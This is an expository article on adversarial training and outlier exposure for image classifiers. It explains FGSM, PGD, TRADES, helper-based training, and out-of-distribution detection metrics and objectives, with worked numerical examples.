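# Adversarial Training and Outlier Exposure: Changing the Training Data or Changing the Training Objective

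## What kinds of input make a trained model fail, and what should it do with each?

Adversarial training and outlier exposure train machine-learning models, most often image classifiers, to handle inputs on which ordinary training leaves them unreliable. Adversarial training uses inputs that an attacker has slightly altered to make the model fail, and rewards the model for still giving the correct label. Outlier exposure uses inputs that belong to none of the model's classes, and rewards low confidence on them. Both methods add new examples and change the training objective, which is the quantity that training tries to minimise. It is therefore not obvious how much is explained by the common distinction between adversarial training as a change to the data and outlier exposure as a change to the objective.

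### How a classifier learns

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Suppose the list has two labels, cat and dog, and the picture shows a dog. The network computes one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. With a logit of 3 for dog and 1 for cat, dog gets about 0.88 and cat about 0.12, so the model answers "dog" with a softmax confidence of 0.88. It is easy to read too much into this number, because softmax only divides a total of 1 among the listed labels. Given a picture of an airplane, the model must still divide that total between cat and dog, and the least confident output possible is 0.5 for each.

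Training needs a measure of how bad an output is, which is the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy. When there is one correct label, it equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that label. For the dog picture this is about 0.13. Had the same output come from a picture of a cat, the loss would be about 2.13, because the correct label got only 0.12. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the average loss over $n$ labelled examples as small as it can:

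$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

This average is the simplest form of the training objective. A designer can change the pictures $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, change the loss $\mathcal{L}$, or add terms to the sum. The distinction between "data" and "objective" is about which of these changes a method makes.

A low average training loss guarantees little about pictures outside the training set. The loss can still be enormous on a picture almost identical to a training picture. Minimizing the average also doesn't require the network to learn what separates animals from airplanes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier, which may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane happens to have the features that tell cats from dogs, even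 though it looks nothing like either animal.

### Altered inputs and unfamiliar inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that the model gets it wrong. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of work on attacks and unfamiliar inputs together, give the standard definition:

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

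The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the input $x$, and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ caps its size. The inputs within that distance of $x$ form the epsilon-ball around it. The subscript $p$ sets how distance is measured. With $p = \infty$, the most common choice for images, the cap applies to each pixel value separately, so a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) argues that changes of this size do not visibly alter images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The ball still contains an enormous number of images, and the attacker needs only one that makes the model fail. Attackers usually search for it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps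 to raise the loss while staying within the budget.

Other inputs can cause failures without an attacker. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. The source can differ in two ways. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the data as a joint distribution over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes while the set of labels stays the same, as when the dog appears at night, out of focus, or as a cartoon. Under semantic shift, the distribution of labels, $P(Y)$, changes because new classes appear, such as the airplane, and $P(X)$ changes with it.

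*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, and an input can show both at once, as a cartoon of an airplane does. In the paper's example of a driving system, a bicycle may be a concept absent from the training data, whereas at night the categories are known but performance may drop. Under this scheme, an adversarial example is a covariate shift because its label has not changed. Karunanayake and colleagues place it closer to the training data than any blur or change of style, and distinguish it only by the malicious intent behind it.

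Researchers also sort new classes by how closely they resemble the old ones. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a wolf would be near OOD and an airplane far OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, does the same for CIFAR-10. Its near group contains photographs of other specific objects, such as bottles and apples, and its far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery.

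The distinction between near and far OOD is less clear than it sounds. For ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes in its standard version, Zhang and colleagues could not separate the two by meaning, so they sorted the test sets by how well existing detectors handled them. This makes near OOD harder there partly by definition. The benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined near OOD as semantic shift alone and far OOD as semantic shift plus an obvious change of style. A detector may therefore succeed on far OOD partly because it picks up the style rather than the new class.

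### The right response to each

How the classifier should respond to an input depends on whether one of its labels is correct. Perturbed and blurry images of a dog still show a dog, so the classifier should label them as dogs. Every available label is wrong for the airplane, so the classifier should give low confidence, which lets another system or a person take over.

| Input to a cat-and-dog classifier | Kind of input | Desired response |
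|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a dog | In-distribution | "Dog" |
| The same photograph, perturbed to change the label | Adversarial example | "Dog" |
| Photograph of a dog at night | Covariate shift | "Dog", in most applications |
| Photograph of a wolf | Near OOD | Low confidence |
| Photograph of an airplane | Far OOD | Low confidence |
| Airplane, perturbed to pass as familiar | Detection attack | Low confidence |
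| Dog, perturbed to look unfamiliar | Detection attack | "Dog" |

In the last two rows, the attacker targets the detector, which decides whether an input is familiar enough to classify, instead of the classifier. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the two possible errors with road scenes. In one, a perturbed mailbox gets past the detector, and the classifier labels it a stop sign. In the other, the detector rejects a perturbed stop sign as unfamiliar, and the car does not stop. Chen and colleagues argue that a small perturbation changes neither what a picture shows nor which distribution it belongs to. By that argument, a detector that flags every perturbed dog image as out-of-distribution (OOD) is wrong, even if the flag prevents a wrong label.

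There is less agreement on whether a model should classify or reject inputs with covariate shift. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found no consensus, as earlier detection benchmarks either left such inputs out or counted them as OOD. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) likewise lists studies on both sides, along with newer ones that sort shifted images case by case. The argument for classifying them is that a human annotator would not call a blurry dog an unknown object, and that every needless rejection discards a usable prediction. The argument for rejecting them is that accuracy often falls under covariate shift, and in some settings a wrong answer is much worse than none.

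The survey by Yang and colleagues gives medical imaging as a case where a model might reject anything that deviates from its training distribution. But the benchmark that Yang, Zhou and Liu published in 2022 includes a COVID-19 classifier, trained on chest X-rays from a single source, that is supposed to keep working on X-rays from other hospitals while rejecting X-rays of bones. These positions are compatible if the choice depends on how harmful a wrong diagnosis is compared with a refused one. For ordinary image classification, classifying shifted inputs rather than rejecting them looks like the better default.

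### How to measure success

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker may perturb each input within a stated budget. A robust accuracy figure means very little without the attack and budget used to measure it, because a stronger attack can only lower the figure.

Measuring detection requires a score and a threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) uses the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability. The lower the model's top probability, the more unusual the input is considered. The most common summary of such a score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input is scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen ID input.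 Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 85.2% for this baseline on far OOD and 76.0% on near OOD. When they added corrupted, restyled and resampled images of the known classes to the familiar inputs, the figures dropped to 72.3% and 60.8%, because the baseline tends to flag a change of appearance as a new class. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, the same baseline did slightly better on near OOD (80.3%) than on far OOD (77.8%), so near OOD is not always harder.

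An AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a deployed system has to use one, and a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many outliers at that threshold. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested a CIFAR-10 detector on photographs of house numbers, where its AUROC was 89.9%. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the familiar images, it missed 51% of the house numbers.

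For this reason many papers also report FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, but they disagree about which inputs are positive. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), which introduced outlier exposure, counts OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) counts ID inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of outliers wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of the familiar inputs.

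FPR95 can differ greatly depending on whether OOD or ID inputs count as positive. Suppose a detector gives 90 of 100 cat and dog photographs an unusualness score of 0.1, the other ten (all blurry) a score of 0.9, and each of 100 airplanes a score of 0.5. A threshold just below 0.5 flags every airplane and ten of the familiar photographs, so FPR95 with OOD as positive is 10%. Accepting 95 of the familiar photographs requires a threshold above 0.9, which also accepts every airplane, so FPR95 with ID as positive is 100%. The AUROC is 90% under either convention.

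For the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 34.7% on one set of outliers, and Hendrycks and colleagues report an average of 34.9% over several. The similarity is a coincidence, because the two numbers measure opposite errors. One treats in-distribution (ID) inputs as the positive class, and the other treats out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs as positive. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that papers cite one another while swapping the two versions without saying so, and proposes writing the positive class as a subscript. Papers still differ on this, with Zhang and colleagues counting OOD as positive and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counting ID. FPR95 values from two papers are comparable only if both use the same convention.

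A detector that has learned nothing has an AUROC of around 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means that the ranking has reversed, so that almost every outlier is ranked as more familiar than almost every familiar input. This rarely happens by accident, but an attacker can cause it by raising the model's confidence on outliers and lowering it on familiar inputs. In *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021), an undefended detector for handwritten digits had a mean AUROC of 0.964 on clean images and 0.051 under PGD, and for five of the ten digits the AUROC under attack was 0.000. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, almost all the earlier detection methods they tested, including ones designed to resist attack, did worse than guessing. Flipping the detector's output would not help, because the flipped detector would misrank clean inputs and the attacker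 could reverse the attack.

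## How does adversarial training work?

Adversarial training adds an attack to each step of ordinary training. Before each update of the network's weights, it searches the epsilon-ball around each labelled picture in a batch for a perturbation that makes the current network's loss as high as possible. It then updates the weights on the perturbed pictures, which keep their original labels. For example, if a perturbation makes the network classify a dog as a cat, the network trains on that perturbed picture with the label "dog".

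The attack and the update use different gradients. The attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values to change the picture so that the loss rises. The update then keeps the perturbed picture fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the weights to lower the loss. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a general version of this loop that leaves several choices open, including where the search starts, which attack it uses and which label the network then trains on. Most of the methods below differ in one or two of these choices.

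### From a pool of examples to a one-step attack

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that would make a network give a chosen wrong label $l$, while keeping every pixel value valid:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l$$

In "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks," Szegedy et al. found adversarial perturbations that were hard to see for every sample on every network they studied. They then trained a small network on handwritten digits, mixing a pool of adversarial examples into the original training set and continually replacing a random part of the pool with new ones. The test error dropped below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with weight decay alone. These errors are on clean digits, so they measure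 ordinary accuracy, not protection against attack. Accuracy improved only when they perturbed the outputs of the network's inner layers as well as the images.

Their search was too slow for large experiments. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta), y)\big)$$

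The sign function discards the size of the gradient and keeps only its direction for each pixel value. Each value then moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel value of 100 becomes either 92 or 108.

Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave in a largely linear way, and in a linear model the output is a weighted sum of the pixel values. With $n$ values and weights of average size $m$, FGSM shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so with $m = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$ the shift is about 0.96. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, it is about 47. Random noise of the same size has far less effect, since roughly half of its changes push the sum up and half push it down. For a linear two-class model, FGSM finds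 the exact worst perturbation, and training against it amounts to changing the loss. For a deep network, FGSM only approximates the worst perturbation.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an objective that mixes the clean loss with the attacked loss:

$$\alpha\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\theta), y\big) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(x';\theta), y\big)$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gave the losses on clean and adversarial images equal weight. It did not test other values because this first guess worked well enough. On handwritten digits, adversarial training reduced the network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error above 86%. The improvement therefore depended on using alterations that were difficult for the network, rather than just any small alterations.

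### The min-max objective and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, dropped the clean half and began from the property that they wanted the finished network to have. It should have a low loss even on the worst perturbation that the budget allows:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

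The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. If the inner maximum is small enough for a given picture, no perturbation within the budget can change the network's answer. Different attacks are then better or worse ways of solving the inner problem. FGSM takes one step towards the maximum, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several and measures the gradient again after each:

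$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}\mathcal{L}(f(x^{t};\theta), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the picture to the epsilon-ball whenever a step leaves it. When the budget applies to each pixel value separately, projection is just clipping. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 and the budget is 8, so that the attacker may use anything from 92 to 108. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 from a random starting point in the ball. If the random start puts this value at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes direction. (The attack climbs the loss, and "descent" is in the name because this is the same as descending its negative.)

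No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, because the loss has many separate peaks inside the ball. To check how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The peaks it found were far apart but almost the same height, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. These results are good evidence that PGD does not usually miss much higher losses that are easy to find, but they are not proof, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist.

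In the outer problem, changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, shows that an update can ignore this under certain conditions, because the gradient computed with the worst perturbation held constant still gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The theorem requires a smooth function and an exact maximum, and adversarial training has neither. Mądry and colleagues used the gradient anyway and found that the loss on attacked training pictures fell steadily.

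The min-max objective is also harder to fit than the ordinary one. The network has to give the right answer throughout a small box around each training picture, not just at the picture itself, which can require a much more complicated decision boundary. In the same experiments, networks that were too small predicted one fixed class for every input, although networks of the same size were accurate after ordinary training.

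### Why the attack has to be repeated

Ordinary data augmentation also trains the network on altered pictures, for example by cropping them or flipping them left to right. These alterations do not depend on the network, so a programmer could make every flipped picture before training begins. Szegedy and colleagues considered such deformations inefficient because they come from the same distribution throughout training, whatever the network still gets wrong.

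An adversarial perturbation depends on the network's weights. After an update changes them, the old perturbation may be harmless while another one in the same ball succeeds. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so it gives the update no information about how the perturbation will change with the weights. The only way to find out is to attack again, so adversarial training computes a new perturbation each time an image comes up, which requires extra passes through the network.

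If adversarial examples were computed once and stored, the network could learn to label those particular images correctly and remain wrong elsewhere in each perturbation ball. Updating the examples during training does not fully remove this danger, because a predictable attack can also leave most of the ball unsearched.

### How a weak attack gives false robustness

The results of Goodfellow and colleagues show a sign of the problem. Their adversarially trained network was fooled by 19.6% of perturbations computed on the original, undefended network, but by only 17.9% of those computed on its own gradients. An attacker who can use the network's own gradients should do at least as well as one who can't, so the single-step method was probably missing some of the worst perturbations.

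The failure is much clearer with larger budgets. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large-budget FGSM examples overfitted to those examples, did poorly on clean pictures and had no robustness to PGD. They attribute this to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces, which a network can learn to recognise. With small budgets, the loss inside the ball is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations, so FGSM is then a reasonable attack to train on.

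Single-step training is still attractive because it takes much less computation, and later work has examined how it fails, usually under the name catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes the failure as sudden, often taking less than one pass through the training data. Accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero, while accuracy under FGSM rises and may even exceed accuracy on clean pictures. Monitoring only FGSM accuracy would therefore hide the failure.

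To see what such a network had learned, Teymourian and colleagues took one trained with a budget of 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM at other strengths. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was still high at 6/255. The weaker attack worked better because training had always used the same long step. The network had lowered its loss near the end of that step but left a region of high loss between there and the clean picture. The researchers call this epsilon overfitting. PGD finds the region easily because it takes small steps.

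The proposed remedy, SORA, keeps the single step but varies its length. It gives each pixel value a random step between zero and a maximum, which it adjusts during training by checking whether the gradient at the perturbed picture still aligns with the direction of the step. If it does, the loss is close to linear and a long step is safe. Otherwise, the loss is curving and SORA reduces the maximum. The check adds almost no computation because the weight update already computes most of what it needs.

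### TRADES

The min-max objective measures only the loss on the attacked picture. If that loss is high, the network may be failing on the clean picture too, or only under attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two cases:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of clean inputs that the network gets wrong. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of clean inputs that the network gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across it. Suppose a network mislabels 10 of 100 clean pictures, and an attacker can change the answer on 35 of the other 90. The natural error is 10%, the boundary error is 35%, and the robust error is their sum,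 45%.

Training cannot minimise these error rates directly, because they change in jumps as pictures cross the boundary. The method that Zhang, Xing and colleagues propose, TRADES, minimises a smooth substitute for each. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, write it in the form that most later work uses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \cdot \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

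CE is the cross-entropy on the clean picture. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction on the attacked picture is from the prediction on the clean one. For predictions $p$ and $q$, it equals $\sum_k p_k \ln(p_k/q_k)$, which is zero when they agree. The weight $\beta$ sets how much this difference counts, and Zhang, Xing and colleagues used values of 1 and 6 in their main experiments.

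TRADES changes the attack as well as the loss. Standard adversarial training searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss on the correct label, whereas TRADES searches for the one that moves the prediction furthest from the prediction on the clean picture. The second term of the TRADES loss measures this divergence without using the label, so unlabeled pictures can contribute to it. At the clean picture, the divergence and its gradient are both zero, so a search starting exactly there would never move. TRADES therefore adds a tiny amount of random noise before the first step.

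Take the cat-and-dog classifier and a picture of a dog. The network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the clean picture and 0.6 under attack. In standard adversarial training only the attacked probability matters, and the loss is $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$. In TRADES the clean term is $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$, and the divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.226$$

With $\beta = 6$ the total is $0.105 + 6 \times 0.226 = 1.46$. The two totals are on different scales, so it means nothing that one is larger. What matters is how each responds when the network's predictions change:

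| Probability of "dog", clean | Probability of "dog", attacked | Standard adversarial training | TRADES, $\beta = 1$ | TRADES, $\beta = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 3.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Standard adversarial training pushes the network to raise the probability of "dog" under attack. Its objective has no separate term for the clean picture, so the first two rows of the table both get 0.51, even though the network gives the clean picture a much higher probability of "dog" in the first. The clean picture still benefits indirectly, because it lies inside the ball and its loss can't exceed the worst loss there.

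TRADES trains the network to classify the clean dog correctly and to give nearly the same prediction on every picture in the ball. The network can close the gap between 0.9 and 0.6 by becoming more confident under attack, which is the desired improvement, or by becoming less confident on the clean picture. With $\beta = 6$, dropping from 0.9 to 0.6 on the clean picture cuts the loss from 1.46 to 0.51, even though the prediction under attack has not improved. With $\beta = 1$, the same change raises the loss from 0.33 to 0.51. $\beta$ therefore controls how much confidence on the clean picture the network loses in exchange for consistency. Real networks show a similar trade-off. When Zhang, Xing and colleagues raised the weight from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 27% to 51% and clean accuracy fell from 91% to 82%.

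They also construct a case in which some trade-off is unavoidable. Inputs are points on a line, and two classes alternate in bands of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the bands makes no errors on clean inputs, but every point is within $\epsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50%, with or without an attack. The example is somewhat artificial, since moving a point into the next band changes its true class, whereas a small change to a photograph of a dog leaves it a photograph of a dog. It shows that clean and robust accuracy can conflict, but not that they must for images.

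### Helper-based adversarial training

A network may lose clean accuracy because adversarial training moves its decision boundary further than the budget requires. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that the distance to the boundary grew unnecessarily along certain adversarial directions. Extra room around the dogs has to come from somewhere, and some of it may belong to the cats. Their method, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds a third term to the TRADES loss:

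$$\gamma \cdot \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x + 2\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big), \qquad \tilde{y} = \arg\max f_{\text{std}}(x+\delta)$$

The helper example $x + 2\delta$ lies twice as far from the clean picture as the attack, in the same direction. Its label $\tilde{y}$ comes from another network, $f_{\text{std}}$, which was trained in the ordinary way on clean pictures only. HAT makes use of how easily perturbations change that network's predictions. If the perturbation changes its prediction from "dog" to "cat", HAT trains the new network to predict "dog" at the edge of the epsilon-ball and "cat" at twice the distance. This encourages the decision boundary to settle between the two points. If the perturbation doesn't change the ordinary network's prediction, the helper label is still "dog", and the helper example doesn't push the boundary back toward the clean picture.

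The helper example usually still looks like a dog to a person, and Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli themselves call these examples wrongly labelled. HAT deliberately gives up correctness outside the budget to improve clean accuracy. They report a notable gain in clean accuracy with no loss of robustness, but that robustness is to attacks within the budget. An attacker who exceeds it would be working in a region where HAT has trained the network to give the wrong answer.

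### Changing the strength or the target

The fixed budget used in training also affects how well a network resists multi-step attacks of different strengths. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained separate networks with PGD at budgets from 0 to 8/255 and tested each at every budget. The best network at a given budget was nearly always the one trained at that budget. On CIFAR-10, a network trained at 1/255 had 87% accuracy against attacks at 1/255, compared with 80% for a network trained at 8/255. Against attacks at 8/255, the first network's accuracy was 21% and the second's was 43%.

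Drawing the budget at random during training produced, on its own, a compromise that was not the best at either end of the range. Hou and Liu also feed the budget into the network as an extra input, which adjusts its internal features to the expected strength of attack. Their objective averages the min-max loss over a distribution of budgets, with additional weight on a budget of zero so that clean pictures are well represented. On CIFAR-10, the single network matched or slightly exceeded most of the specialised ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, it sometimes fell behind. With the larger of two architectures, it reached 22% at 8/255, against 40% for the network trained at that budget. In practice, the defender must also choose a budget to feed in without knowing the attacker's.

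Another option is to vary the strength from picture to picture. Researchers disagree about how to treat pictures that the network labels correctly but that lie close to the decision boundary. Some methods give them more weight because they are the easiest to attack, while others, including HAT, train less aggressively on them. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tested this on CIFAR-10. They found the pictures that an attack could cause the network to misclassify with a tenth of the usual budget, and reduced the training perturbation for those pictures to that level or to zero. Robustness hardly changed, and clean accuracy improved with a suitable small perturbation. Weakening the perturbation on the remaining pictures seriously reduced robustness. These results support using weaker perturbations for pictures near the boundary, at least when they are identified in this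 way.

Wang and colleagues accordingly use a smaller, fixed share of the budget for those pictures, and they also change the target. They take two augmented versions of the same picture, attack both, and blend the attacked versions. An additional loss term trains the network to make its prediction on the blend match the same blend of its predictions on the two versions before the attack. If the network gave "dog" 0.9 on one version and 0.7 on the other, the target for an equal blend is 0.8, whereas standard adversarial training would use 1. They argue that a network can keep its answer fixed under attack without treating every perturbed picture as identical to the original, and that forcing it to do so complicates the decision boundary and reduces clean accuracy.

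## How does outlier exposure work?

Outlier exposure trains the network on a large collection of outliers, called auxiliary outliers. Because these have no correct label, the training rewards the network for spreading its probability evenly over the labels. Adversarial training doesn't need this kind of target because it can reuse each picture's original label.

### The objective and one training step

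Hendrycks and colleagues keep the ordinary loss on ID inputs and add a weighted loss on outliers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta),y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{aux}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}(f(x';\theta))\big]$$

For a classifier with $K$ classes, the outlier loss is the cross-entropy between a uniform target and the network's probabilities:

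$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k(x')$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, and classification accuracy hardly changed at these values. They usually fine-tuned an already trained classifier, making ten passes through the data in most image experiments and two in the text experiments. Training with outliers from the beginning sometimes worked better.

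Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) adopted this image set-up in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, drawing 128 labelled ID pictures and 256 unlabelled outliers at each step. The network computes probabilities for both batches. The training code then averages the ordinary cross-entropy over the labelled pictures and the outlier loss over the outliers, multiplies the second average by $\lambda$ and adds the two. It updates the weights once to lower the sum. It does not search over pixel values, so the outliers stay unchanged. With the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, one pass uses about 100,000 outliers. If the collection is smaller, the code can go through it again, as Shah (2026) did in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* with 1,600 outliers and 8,527 photographs of apple leaves.

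The detector requires no outliers at test time. It compares each input's maximum softmax probability with a threshold, which the designer sets using held-out ID images. If 95% of those images have a maximum probability of at least 0.70, then 0.70 is a natural threshold. The detector rejects any input below the threshold and keeps the predicted label for the rest. This method depends on the network responding to unseen outliers as it does to the training outliers, so a fair test needs outliers from a different source.

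### A worked example

Suppose a classifier knows cats, dogs and trucks, and one of the outliers is a school bus. The network gives "truck" a probability of 0.90 and the other two classes 0.05 each. The outlier loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{3}\big(\ln 0.90 + \ln 0.05 + \ln 0.05\big) = 2.03$$

The outlier loss is lowest when every class gets a probability of one third, where it equals $\ln 3 = 1.10$. The excess of 0.93 over this minimum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the prediction from the uniform distribution. Some papers use that divergence as the outlier loss, which doesn't affect training because the two differ by a constant.

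The gradient with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k - 1/K$. Here it is 0.57 for "truck" and −0.28 for each of the others. Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the truck logit and raises the other two. If the update could change the logits directly, a step of size 1 would bring the probabilities to about 0.79, 0.10 and 0.10, and the loss to 1.59. The gradient shrinks as the prediction flattens and reaches zero when each class has probability one third.

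A real update changes the weights, and the network applies the same weights to the bus and to every truck in the labelled batch. The loss on the trucks pushes the truck logit up, while the loss on the bus pushes it down. The network can lower both losses only by using features that distinguish buses from trucks, which ordinary training on cats, dogs and trucks did not require it to learn.

The detector uses only the highest probability, whereas the loss depends on all of them and rises steeply as any of them nears zero, so the two can rank predictions differently. A prediction of (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) has a loss of 1.78 and (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) has a loss of 1.24, although the detector would score the second as more familiar.

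### Are uniform targets too strong?

A school bus does resemble a truck more than a cat, and a uniform target trains the network to ignore this. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, call the result over-softening and argue that it makes detection worse. Their method, adaptive confidence outlier exposure (AOE), replaces the uniform target with a softened copy of the network's own prediction. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax:

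$$q_T = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x';\theta)/T\big)$$

With $T = 2$, the target for the school bus is (0.68, 0.16, 0.16). The gradient on the truck logit is then $0.90 - 0.68 = 0.22$, compared with 0.57 for the uniform target. "Truck" remains the most likely class, but the network becomes less sure of it. AOE recomputes the target at every step, and any $T$ above 1 makes the target flatter than the current prediction, so training keeps pushing the output toward uniform, but more gently.

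AOE learns a temperature between 1 and 10 during training. One loss term pushes the temperature up, because the term is lower when the softened predictions are close to uniform. Another pushes it towards 1, because that term is lower when the softened predictions agree with the original ones. Training can update the temperature and the weights together or alternately. In the reported runs, the temperature settled between 1.5 and 2, then fell slowly towards the end.

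The theoretical argument for AOE is weak. Wan and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gap between average confidence on ID inputs and on outliers, and read it as a warning against flattening too much. But in the regime the proof assumes, and ignoring a remainder term, the bound keeps rising as the outlier predictions get flatter, for any given spread. A perfectly flat prediction is also the best output on an outlier for a detector that thresholds the top probability. If uniform targets do harm, the harm more likely comes from their side effects on the features the network needs to recognize real trucks.

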